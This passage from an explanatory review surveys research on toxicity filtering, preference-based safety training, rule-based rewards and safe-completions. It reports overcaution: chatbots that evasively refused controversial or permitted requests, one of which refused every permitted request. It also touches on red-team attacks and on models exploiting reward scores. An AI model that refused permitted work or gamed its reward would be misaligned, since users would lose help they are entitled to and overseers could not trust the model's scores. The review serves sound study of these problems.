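To check whether the improvement was real, Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations from each version of the model. They included extra continuations with high Perspective scores and weighted the ratings to correct for this. The average human rating and the average Perspective score fell together as the methods became stronger. So the models had become less toxic, and Perspective scores put the methods in roughly the right order.

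After strong mitigation, people disagreed with Perspective about most of the continuations it still scored above 0.75, which they found harmless. One, scored 0.90, described an India pale ale with a hint of fennel pollen. Another, scored 0.95, advertised double bass and bassoon lessons.

As the previous section explained, when toxic outputs become rarer, false positives make up a larger share of the flags. Once most flags are false positives, developers who keep reducing the number of flags will mostly be training the model to avoid harmless text.

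They may also be training it to avoid writing about particular groups of people. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of those from the model with the strictest training filter. This share could rise without the filtered model writing about gay people more often, because other kinds of flagged text had become rarer. To estimate roughly how many such flags were wrong, one of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

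The human ratings also have weaknesses. With all three methods combined, the sample contained only three continuations in the top band of Perspective scores, too few to estimate an error rate reliably. The raters also disagreed fairly often, because the instructions left open whether sarcasm, a neutral report of a crime or rudeness towards Nazis should count as toxic.

Filtering also had side effects on text about minorities. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering the training text raised the loss more for actresses than for male actors. Among the four American ethnic groups tested, the loss rose most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. The earlier bound showed that a small change in loss can hide a large bias, so these visible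 gaps are worrying.

### Dialect

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) studied dialect by comparing tweets in African-American English with versions of the same tweets in what they call White-aligned English. The paired tweets have roughly the same subject, so a difference between the two sets is more likely to come from the dialect.

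One study applied several methods to a medium-sized GPT-2 and measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss per token. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on non-toxic tweets that mentioned minority identities. These correspond to increases in loss of 0.74 and 1.46 per token.

Another method, GeDi, steers generation with adjustable strength by combining the model's probabilities for each token with those of a second, smaller model. With no steering, perplexity was already about three times as high on the African-American English tweets, and at the strongest setting plotted it was almost 400 times as high. Xu and colleagues used a much weaker setting for their main comparison, but the gap widened steadily as they increased the steering.

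They also gave the models the first halves of 100 tweets, 50 in each dialect, and asked crowdworkers to choose between each detoxified continuation and one from plain GPT-2. The detoxified models were less toxic, but their continuations were usually worse, and the decline was larger for African-American English. For example, crowdworkers chose GeDi's continuation as the more on-topic one half as often for prompts in African-American English as for prompts in the other dialect.

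This seems to conflict with the DeepMind ratings, in which quality barely changed, but the methods and questions differed. The DeepMind raters judged each text separately on a three-point scale, and a forced choice between two texts can pick up differences too small to change such a rating. The classifiers in the dialect study were also trained on comments from news sites but used to steer the generation of tweets, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge probably made the results worse.

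They attribute the gap to the classifier's labelled training data. Annotators who don't know African-American English may mistake ordinary phrases for rude ones. Abusive comments also often target minorities, so the names of those groups appear frequently in the toxic examples. A classifier trained on this data learns to treat the dialect and the names as signs of toxicity, and using its score to steer the model more strongly makes the model avoid both more.

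The classifier's bias can distort the measurement as well as the model. Welbl and colleagues prompted their models with tweets in each dialect and found that, even after the strictest training filter, the automatically scored probability of toxicity was 0.22 for African-American English and 0.14 for White-aligned English. Human raters found no clear difference, giving the continuations average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, with standard errors of about the same size.

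### Scores that change over time

A benchmark score can also change when the model and its outputs stay the same. Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without telling users. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues resubmitted the 2020 prompts to Perspective for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The number of prompts rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the paper gives it as 49%. The top quarter of the scale, which had originally contained 25,000 full sentences, now contained only about 5,000.

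They then rescored the saved outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that used Perspective to rank models by toxicity. The toxicity figures of 13 models changed, which moved 24 models to new positions. OpenAI's `text-curie-001` went from 35th place to 23rd, although its outputs were the same. The least toxic models mostly kept their places. Rescoring also lowered the expected maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a recently published mitigation method, from 33.2% to 23.6%. A researcher who compared a new method with the published figure might therefore have credited it with an improvement that came entirely from changes to Perspective.

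Comparisons among the DeepMind models that Welbl and colleagues trained should be fairly safe if they scored them all at around the same time. But they copied the GPT-2 figures from the 2020 paper, and one of those figures is the baseline for their claimed 17-fold improvement on non-toxic prompts. Changes to Perspective between the two studies could explain some of that gap.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all the texts in a comparison at the same time, but this will soon be impossible with Perspective. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will close after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool. Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests for access in February. From January 2027, nobody will be able to run the 2020 test on a new model with Perspective, the test's original scorer.

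Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study the Perspective scorer, including 29 that used it to filter training text and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. They have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can compare later classifiers against this archive, but it has no scores for new text.

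Their review also questions whether Perspective is suitable for filtering web pages. They report that it scored only the first 501 characters of any input, an undocumented limit. If the limit already applied in 2021, a long page that became abusive only after that point would have passed even the strictest DeepMind filter. They also dispute treating a score as the probability that a text is toxic, as both the 2020 and 2021 experiments do. Jigsaw adjusted the scores using a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, a larger share than in any ordinary collection of web pages.

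Hartmann and colleagues are particularly critical of using the same tool to filter the training text and evaluate the resulting model. If the tool wrongly flags friendly conversations about being gay, it will give a good score to a model that never learned to write them. Human ratings can help, as they did in the DeepMind study, but raters who see only the model's output may not notice which topics are missing.

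### Labelling flagged text instead of removing it

If removing text makes a model less capable, a developer could instead keep the text and label the bad parts. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches by training small models of 124 million parameters each on the same amount of text.

To score toxicity, the researchers used Detoxify, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's data. In the filtering version, they discarded documents with a poor average score and repeated the rest to make up for the lost text. In the labelling version, called conditional training, they kept every document and put a marker before each sentence to show whether it had scored as good or bad. The model learned to predict both kinds of sentence and to associate each with its marker. To generate text, the researchers prompted the model with the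 good marker.

Ordinary training produced an average toxicity score of 0.0141, and conditional training reduced it to 0.0011. Filtering gave the second-largest reduction but lost some accuracy on LAMBADA. Conditional training scored slightly higher on LAMBADA than ordinary training. The researchers also tried several ways of adjusting the training loss according to the score, but most of these either did little to reduce the undesired output or weakened the model's abilities more.

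Gehman and colleagues had tried a similar marker in 2020, but it lowered GPT-2's probability of toxicity on non-toxic prompts only from 0.48 to 0.44. But they introduced it after the main training, on a comparatively small set of documents, and marked whole documents. Korbak and colleagues found that marking individual sentences worked substantially better. Introducing markers early also helped. In a separate experiment on personal information, such as names and email addresses, a model trained with markers throughout had an undesired-output score of 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for a model trained with them only in the second half.

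The researchers also trained models to write Python code that follows PEP 8, the language's style guide, using a program that checks fixed rules as the scorer. On this task, filtering produced fewer violations than labelling. Filtering greatly reduced ability by one measure, which was how far the model's output differed from that of a much larger model. But filtering did better on a test of whether the code worked, at least when the model had 100 attempts at each problem. So the better method depended on the task and on which ability the developer wanted to keep.

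The code experiment also shows that fixed rules work well as scorers when the undesired behaviour is a matter of form. For example, a program can accurately check whether a line breaks a style rule. Some personal information can be detected in the same way. The researchers used patterns to find email addresses and card numbers, but used a trained model to find people's names.

The size of the toxicity result is uncertain for two reasons. First, Detoxify both labelled the training text and scored the outputs, with no human ratings as a check. Hartmann and colleagues quote a warning from its documentation that it is biased against vulnerable minorities and treats swearing as toxic whatever the author meant. Some of the thirteen-fold drop could therefore come from the model learning to avoid harmless text. Second, the models were tiny, and the balance between filtering and labelling may be different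 in large ones.

A labelled model still contains what it learned from the bad sentences. During ten rounds of an automated attack that generated prompts to provoke toxic replies, the toxicity scores of every version kept rising, although the labelled model stayed far below the ordinary one. Anyone who controls how generation starts could also use the bad marker. This may be acceptable for rudeness, but the developer would probably prefer a model that had never learned instructions for making a dangerous virus.

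### Newer filters for pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined filtering and labelling in a larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored each text from 0 to 5 for how unsafe it was, using both a language model prompted with written criteria and a small classifier trained on about 10,000 examples that GPT-4 models had labelled. They used the higher of the two scores, which improves recall because a harmful text passes only if both scorers miss it, but also combines the two scorers' false positives.

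The researchers made those errors less harmful by rewriting unsafe pages instead of only discarding them. In one example, a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. A model trained on the new version can still learn that lynchings happened and why they were wrong. But the excerpt in the paper omits the year and the town, so rewriting can lose information too.

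They turned the most harmful texts into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and into educational articles about ethics. They also inserted a marker into harmful passages during training. When the trained model generates text, a search procedure favours continuations that make this marker unlikely. This extends conditional training by using the marker as a warning throughout the reply.

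The share of attacks that produced harmful output fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. Maini and colleagues report no loss on standard language benchmarks but a modest loss of helpfulness, because the model refused some harmless requests. These figures are for the complete method, which includes rewritten pages, refusals, markers and a special search, so the improvement can't be credited to the filter alone.

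In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. Training such a model to refuse is a weak defence, because someone who downloads it can train it to stop refusing. If the model never learned the material, that person has to teach it from the beginning.

The filter combines a word list with a classifier. A language model extracted technical terms from 24,453 papers and other documents on the dangerous subject, and a program searched the training text for those terms. Documents with fewer than two matches stayed in. In the full version, documents with two or more matches went to a classifier, trained on 198,184 examples, many of them labelled by experts, which checked whether each document was about the dangerous material. This second step matters because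 words such as "pathogen" often appear in ordinary medical writing.

The list also reduces the computation the classifier needs. It flagged under 10% of documents, and running the classifier on only those took about 0.83% as much computation as training the model. If flagged documents are about as long as others, running it on every document would have taken around 10% as much as training.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of them from a mixture with more instructional and specialist material. They used the list alone for one model, and for another they added the classifier in the final stage. The table gives the share of documents each filter removed.

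| | First 500 billion tokens | Last 50 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| List throughout | 8.42% (list) | 9.36% (list) |
| Classifier added at the end | 8.42% (list) | 4.96% (list, then classifier) |

In the final stage, the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents that the list had flagged, though some of those decisions may have been wrong.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related biology text. O'Brien and colleagues report that this was more than ten times the resistance of the best existing methods applied after pretraining, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. That last finding may not extend to ordinary microbiology, which a filter list containing "pathogen" is most likely to damage. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example from a web search. No defence the researchers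 tested withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied information.

The side effects were much smaller than in the DeepMind result, but the filters removed different things. Removing 8% or 9% of documents on a fairly narrow subject leaves most kinds of writing intact, while DeepMind's strictest toxicity filter removed 78% of all pages, across every subject.

Comparing these two biology models comes closer than the other experiments here to separating the effect of a word list from that of a classifier, because both models had the same list and the same data for the first 500 billion tokens. However, in the second model, the researchers replaced the removed documents with others that the list had caught and the classifier had approved, so the final training text differed by more than the documents the classifier had saved from removal. The comparison also tests only the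 effect of adding a classifier to a list, and only for the last eleventh of the training. Measuring what the list contributes beyond saving computation would require another model, filtered by the classifier alone.

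## Experiments that train with preference data, harm scores or written rules

Filtering the training text removes bad examples, but it doesn't teach a chatbot how to reply when someone asks for help with a bank robbery. Developers teach that later by rewarding some responses over others, based on people's comparisons, a harm classifier or written rules. Training with any of these can leave the model willing to help with harmful requests or make it refuse harmless ones.

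### Anthropic's evasive assistant

The AI company Anthropic encountered needless refusals early. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers talk to language models and choose between two replies at each turn. Some crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one, which the researchers then treated as the worse of the pair. The main dataset had about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

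The two goals conflicted. A reward model trained mainly on one set of comparisons did much worse than random guessing on the other. Training on a mixture of both sets fixed this, and the team used the resulting model's scores to train its chatbots.

Earlier in the project, many of those chatbots gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, the assistant also often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation.

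Bai and colleagues think training pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. To score well on a harmful request, a model only has to recognise it and reply with something like "I can't answer that", which is much easier to learn than helping someone well. During training, the harmlessness score climbed to the top of its range in the comparison data, while the helpfulness score stayed well within its range.

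The team's method of collecting data made this worse. After each choice, the conversation continued from the more harmful reply, so the crowdworkers rarely saw a good response to a harmful request after the first turn. A good response might explain why the request is harmful and try to talk the user out of it, which the researchers call "hostage negotiation". The comparisons showed the model what to avoid but contained few examples of anything better than a refusal. *Constitutional AI* gives a simpler explanation, which is that the crowdworkers rewarded evasiveness. Both explanations can be true, since crowdworkers will choose an evasive reply over a harmful one if those are the only two options.

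As a partial fix, the team used a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training. They also recommended that other developers ask crowdworkers to choose the best reply instead of the worst.

### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

A single reward model has to express the whole trade-off between helpfulness and harm in one number. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a separate model for each. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

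Crowdworkers first labelled each response as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and as harmful otherwise. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness, so crowdworkers don't have to decide which matters more. Separate rankings also made the labels more consistent. Crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

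The researchers trained an ordinary reward model $R$ on the helpfulness rankings. On the harm rankings and safety labels they trained a cost model $C$, which gives more harmful responses higher scores. For a pair in which $y_h$ is the more harmful response and $y_l$ the less harmful one, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_h)-C(y_l)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_h\,C(y_h)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big),$$

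where $s$ is $+1$ for a response labelled harmful and $-1$ for one labelled safe. The first term is the usual loss for a comparison. The other two push harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it, which gives the cost the natural zero that an ordinary reward model lacks. If a vague set of bomb instructions and a detailed one are both harmful, both should score above zero, with the detailed one higher.

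Training then maximises the average reward subject to a limit on the average cost:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C = \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0,$$

where a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. The researchers would have preferred to keep the cost of every single response below zero, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that. An average can hide serious failures. For example, nine responses with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 10 average −0.8, which satisfies the limit when $d$ is zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists later methods that change this part. One of them, HC-RLHF, replaces the limit on the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability.

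To enforce the limit, the algorithm subtracts a penalty of $\lambda J_C$ from the average reward and keeps adjusting the multiplier $\lambda$. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a multimodal version of the method, gives the update as

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. If the model is too harmful and $J_C$ is 2, $\lambda$ rises to 1.22. If the model is comfortably within the limit and $J_C$ is −2, $\lambda$ falls to 0.82. The penalty therefore grows while the model breaks the limit and shrinks once it doesn't, which leaves more room to improve helpfulness.

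Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot, and ran the whole process three times. From the second round, they added prompts that had provoked harmful responses. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca's responses to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. The final model also became more helpful, leading Alpaca by 364 Elo points in human comparisons, which is equivalent to winning about 89% of the time.

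The drop in harm is impressive, but Alpaca gave harmful responses to half of these prompts, which left a lot of room to improve. The 2.45% figure also doesn't measure over-refusal, since a model that refused everything would score 0%. The helpfulness ratings make blanket refusal unlikely, but they don't show how often the model refused harmless requests.

The researchers also compared the method with simpler ones after a single round, using GPT-4 as the judge. They first replaced the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

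They then replaced the cost model with the raw score of a safety classifier, and harmlessness improved much less. A classifier learns only whether a response is safe or harmful. Comparisons also rank harmful responses against each other, and safe ones too, so a model trained on them can reward a harmful model for becoming slightly less harmful. But the cost model learned from both comparisons and safety labels, so the result supports combining the two kinds of data and doesn't show that preference data alone would do better.

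### Sparrow's preference model and rule classifier

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow using 23 specific rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". They used these rules instead of asking crowdworkers to judge "harm" in general, which leaves crowdworkers to decide for themselves what harm includes.

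In one task, raters read a conversation and chose the best of several replies, and their choices were used to train a preference reward model. In another, each rater received one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it and then reported whether it had. These reports were used to train a classifier that reads a conversation together with a rule and estimates the probability that the chatbot broke the rule.

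The reward for reinforcement learning combined the preference score with the classifier's average score over all the rules. To put the two on comparable scales, the system subtracted each one's running mean and divided by its running standard deviation before adding them together. Small extra rewards encouraged concise, well-formed replies.

The best version of Sparrow also drafted eight replies at a time, half of them using web searches, and sent the one with the highest value of

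$$\frac{e^{P}}{e^{P}+e^{\bar P}}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} r_i\right)^{1/n}.$$

Here $P$ is the reply's preference score, $\bar P$ is the average preference score on a validation set, and $r_i$ is the probability that the reply follows rule $i$. The first factor is 0.5 for an average reply and approaches 1 for an excellent one.

With this many rules, a single violation has little effect. If a reply certainly follows 22 rules but has only a 1% chance of following the last, the second factor is still 0.82. If its preference score is one point above average, its total is 0.60. A reply with an average preference score that follows every rule totals 0.50, so the system would send the first reply, even though it almost certainly breaks a rule.

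Even so, raters who were trying to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in only 8% of conversations. When the researchers trained a model on the preference score alone, raters liked its replies much more than the original model's, but the new model also broke more rules. One likely reason is that many of the people who chose the best replies had never worked with the rules, and may have picked replies that broke them without noticing. Adding the rule score reduced violations, as did adding hostile conversations to the training prompts, and using both reduced them most.

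Sparrow did not get better at following the rules about stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions and insults. The team had collected less data on these, partly to protect raters from upsetting material. Web searches also sometimes turned up convincing support for an answer that Sparrow shouldn't have given.

Glaese and colleagues also tested whether specific rules help a classifier. They trained one classifier to judge each rule separately and another to say only whether a conversation broke any rule. They measured the probability that each classifier would give a higher score to a random conversation that broke a rule than to a random one that didn't. The probability was 0.85 for the classifier with specific rules and 0.77 for the general one. With half the training data, the figures were 0.81 and 0.69. The test set contained only about 160 conversations, and they trained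 the two classifiers differently, so the rules may not explain the whole gap. But people also agreed more about specific rules than about harm in general.

Rules applied to one conversation at a time can't detect a pattern across many conversations. On ambiguous questions about people from different groups, reinforcement learning raised the model's average bias score from 0.05 to 0.10, where 0 means no bias and 1 means always choosing the stereotype. Much of the increase seems to have come from the model saying "I don't know" less often, so training a model to be less evasive can raise its bias score.

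### Fitting OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Sparrow's rule classifier needed more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI built rule-based rewards that use an LLM judge instead, and they labelled only 518 responses by hand, to tune the wording of the judge's questions.

Their policy assigns each request to one of three types of response. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the chatbot can't help. A soft refusal, for users who talk about harming themselves, also acknowledges how the person feels. The third type is to comply. For each type, rules rank the possible combinations of propositions. When the policy calls for a hard refusal, for example, a plain refusal is ideal, a refusal that scolds the user is worse, and a response with the forbidden content is worst.

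The weighted sum in the total reward $R_{\text{tot}}$ includes the judge's probability for each proposition and the estimated probability that the response belongs to each of five classes, from ideal to disallowed. The system estimates the class probabilities by multiplying the proposition probabilities and rescaling the results. The sum has between 18 and 23 terms, depending on the type of request.

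To choose the weights, the researchers had a language model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that it should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a response that complied. The rules already determined the order, so nobody had to rank them. An algorithm then adjusted the weights to reduce the hinge loss, which for a better response $c_a$ and a worse one $c_b$ is

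$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(c_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(c_a)\big).$$

The loss is zero once the better response leads by at least one point.

Suppose a user asks for working malware. One response is "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" and the other is "That is a disgusting request and I won't do it".

| | Weight | Plain refusal | Scolding refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | – | 0.30 | 0.50 |
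| Probability of a short apology | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| Probability of a refusal | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Probability of judgemental language | −0.5 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Total reward | | 1.75 | 1.03 |

The reward model scores the scolding slightly higher, but the rules put the plain refusal ahead by 0.725. The loss is therefore 0.275, and the algorithm will change the weights to widen the gap. If it changed only the weight on judgemental language, from −0.5 to −1.2, the plain refusal would total 1.74 and the scolding 0.40. The lead would then exceed one point, so this pair would have no further effect on the weights.

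With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough. If the policy changes, developers can rewrite the questions and refit the weights without collecting new comparisons from people.

### Did the rules beat human safety data?

Mu and colleagues compared three models. The helpful-only model had no safety training data. The human-data model also learned from the ratings of annotators who knew the policy and scored four responses to each safety prompt from 1 to 7. The third model used rule-based rewards on top of the helpful-only reward model.

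The main test used human raters. For further checks, the researchers used harmless prompts from XSTest and prompts that a moderation classifier had flagged as unsafe in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. For the last row below, Meta's guard model, Llama Guard 2, scored the responses.

| | Helpful-only | Human safety data | Rule-based rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not unsafe (human raters) | 93.64% | 100% | 97.27% |
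| Not over-refusing (human raters) | 98.13% | 84.70% | 97.01% |
| F1 (human raters) | 95.8 | 91.7 | 97.1 |
| Not over-refusing (XSTest) | 100% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Not unsafe (WildChat) | 85.67% | 98.76% | 95.19% |

The $F_1$ score here is the harmonic mean of the first two rows. In the human ratings, rule-based rewards cut over-refusal from 15.3% to 3.0% but led to some unsafe responses. All three models did about equally well on standard tests of general ability.

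The $F_1$ score makes this result look clearer than it is. The helpful-only model scored 95.8, well above the human-data model and only 1.3 points below the rule-based one, yet Llama Guard flagged 14% of its responses to the WildChat prompts as unsafe. The score is a poor guide to safety because it ranks this model above one with no unsafe responses.

Part of the problem is the mix of prompts. The raters judged that 283 prompts should be answered and 70 refused. The published percentages and standard errors suggest that the safety figures cover about 330 responses, most of them to harmless prompts. If so, the rule-based model's 97.27% means nine unsafe responses. If all unsafe responses came from the 70 dangerous prompts, the rule-based model failed on about 13% of those prompts and the helpful-only model on about 30%. Measuring safety on the dangerous prompts alone would then give an $F_1$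 of about 92 for both the rule-based and human-data models, and about 82 for the helpful-only model.

The over-refusal figures also depend on fewer prompts than they seem to. The human evaluation included 198 harmless XSTest prompts, and the human-data model refused only 4.5% of those, or about nine, in the automated test. If it refused about as many in the human evaluation, about 30 of its roughly 40 over-refusals were on WildChat prompts that the moderation classifier had flagged as unsafe and the raters later judged permitted.

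Those raters were researchers on the team who knew the policy well and didn't see which model had written each response. But they decided both which requests were permitted and whether each response was right. Outside raters might have considered some of those refusals sensible.

On WildChat, Llama Guard classified 1.2% of the human-data model's responses as unsafe, compared with 4.8% of the rule-based model's, and two other automated scorers also rated the human-data model safer. The two models had different trade-offs between safety and over-refusal, so a fairer test would compare their over-refusal at the same level of safety.

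One of the paper's side experiments comes close to this. It used large weights set by hand, and the resulting model was about as safe as the human-data model but refused far fewer permitted requests. This is probably better evidence for rule-based rewards than the headline scores, although the experiment used smaller models and an automated measure that used the same judging questions as the training reward.

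### A model that refused everything

The human-data model in that comparison was the team's second attempt. The first had a perfect safety score because it refused every permitted request in the evaluation.

Mu and colleagues traced this to the comparison data. For prompts that called for a refusal, the data contained many refusals with high ratings. Permitted prompts should have had refusals with low ratings, but only about a third had one. Annotators had been told to collect varied responses, but not how many should be refusals. As a result, refusals with high ratings outnumbered those with low ratings three to one.

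Under the formula for paired comparisons, if refusals win three comparisons out of four, a reward model that can recognise a refusal but ignores the request will minimise its loss by scoring refusals $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 points, above other responses. If refusals won exactly half the time, ignoring the request would give no advantage, and the model could reduce its loss only by learning which requests should be refused.

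A real reward model takes the request into account, but the imbalance still had a large effect, even though safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. On permitted prompts, the faulty reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Because refusing is much easier to learn than answering helpfully, a small additional incentive was then enough for reinforcement learning to converge on refusals.

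To fix the problem, the team replaced one of the weaker responses to each permitted prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. The new model no longer refused everything, but it still had the 15.3% over-refusal rate in the main test. A rule-based reward doesn't depend on this balance in the same way, because the judge can directly penalise any refusal of a permitted request during training, provided that the system has sorted the request correctly. In a smaller experiment, adding the rules to the reward model trained on human safety data reduced over-refusal by 16 percentage points.

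Annotators' preferences can also teach a model unintended behaviour. In one of the team's experiments, some annotators preferred replies about self-harm that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which doesn't help users in other countries.

Balancing the training examples is still a common remedy for over-refusal. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) adds harmless requests that look dangerous, and rewards the model for reasoning about safety and concluding that it should answer. But *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) argues that existing methods only partly solve the problem. Its method rewards the model's reasoning and final answer separately, so that the model can think through a risky request instead of cutting its reasoning short, as long as the answer is safe.

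### Safe-completions

All of this work treats refusal as the right response to some requests, so the model has to guess what the user intends. OpenAI's o3, which had this kind of training, fully answered a technical question about setting off fireworks by remote control. It refused when the user worded the same question to sound slightly more suspicious.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method that OpenAI used for GPT-5 instead. It judges the content of the response. One scorer gives a safety score $s$ between 0 and 1, with 0 for a severe violation of the policy. Another gives a helpfulness score $h$ between 0 and 1, which can be high either because the response does what the user asked or because it offers a useful, safe alternative. The reward is the product,

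$$r = h \cdot s.$$

Suppose the reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety. A full answer to a dangerous question with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety of 0.1 gets 0.09. A bare refusal with a helpfulness of 0.1 and a safety of 1 gets 0.10. A general overview that leaves out the dangerous details might have a helpfulness of 0.6 and a safety of 1, which gives it 0.60, so training favours the overview.

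When a developer adds a rule score to a reward model's score, as in rule-based rewards, a high enough helpfulness reward can outweigh the penalty for harm. Multiplying the scores prevents this for the worst responses, because a safety score of 0 makes the whole reward 0. But it also makes the safety scorer's mistakes more serious. If the scorer gives 0 to a harmless chemistry answer, that answer gets no reward, however helpful it is.

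In the most informative experiment, Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and had a language model grade four responses to each. The version trained with safe-completions was safer on "dual-use" requests, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe on the rest, though slightly worse on malicious requests. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less severe.

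Its safe responses were also more helpful, by over a point on a four-point scale when the request was malicious. This is partly a result of the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and any response with safety advice a higher one. The new method trains the model to offer such advice. On harmless requests, where over-refusal would show up, the gain was significant but small.

Human reviewers supported the main finding. They judged responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour by their own standards instead of OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the new version's responses as safe, compared with 87% of the other's. Clearly unsafe responses fell by a third. The reviewers found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other in 30%, and the rest were ties.

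GPT-5 improved on o3 by larger margins, scoring 9 percentage points higher on safety for dual-use requests and 10 points higher for malicious ones. But GPT-5 was also more capable and trained on different data, so the new reward may explain only part of the improvement.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in research from bare refusals towards safe responses that give reasons and suggest alternatives. Safe-completions are good evidence of that shift, but the experiment compared them with refusal training, so it doesn't show whether graded rules work better than human preference data.

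### Rubrics and comparisons

Some later experiments come closer to comparing graded rules with other rewards. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) trained a model on scores from an LLM judge that used a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, this model did slightly but consistently better than one trained with a judge that gave each answer a general rating. HealthBench also marks answers with rubrics, which may have favoured the new method, and it tests medical quality more than safety.

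*RUBAS* (2026) applies rubrics to the safety of agents, which are language models that use tools such as email or web browsers to carry out tasks. It compares its rubric reward with several alternatives, including a fixed formula that checks which tools the agent used and whether it refused, and a reward based on a guard model's verdicts. It also tests direct preference optimisation, which trains the agent on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. The researchers chose those pairs with the same rubric, so this comparison tests the training algorithm and can't show how well human preferences would have worked.

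Some evidence suggests that comparisons work better than separate scores for agents. In one experiment, *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) replaced an LLM judge's comparisons between pairs of attempts at a task with a single score for each attempt. The agent's refusal rate on harmful tasks fell from 87% to 79%, and its score on harmless tasks fell from 0.61 to 0.54. According to the paper, one score per attempt can't reliably separate an agent that refuses at the start from one that stops only after doing part of the damage. A judge that sees both attempts side by side can prefer the earlier refusal.

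## Experiments on models that learn to exploit the score

Every reward in the previous section only approximates what the developer wants. Training that optimises such a reward too strongly can keep raising the score while the responses get worse, which is called overoptimisation. Observing this directly would require people to rate thousands of responses at every stage of training.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human judgements by using a reward model instead. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which OpenAI had trained on human comparisons, as the true quality of a response. This "gold" model picked the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used its choices to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised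 a chatbot against one proxy at a time and used the gold model's scores to track "true" quality throughout.

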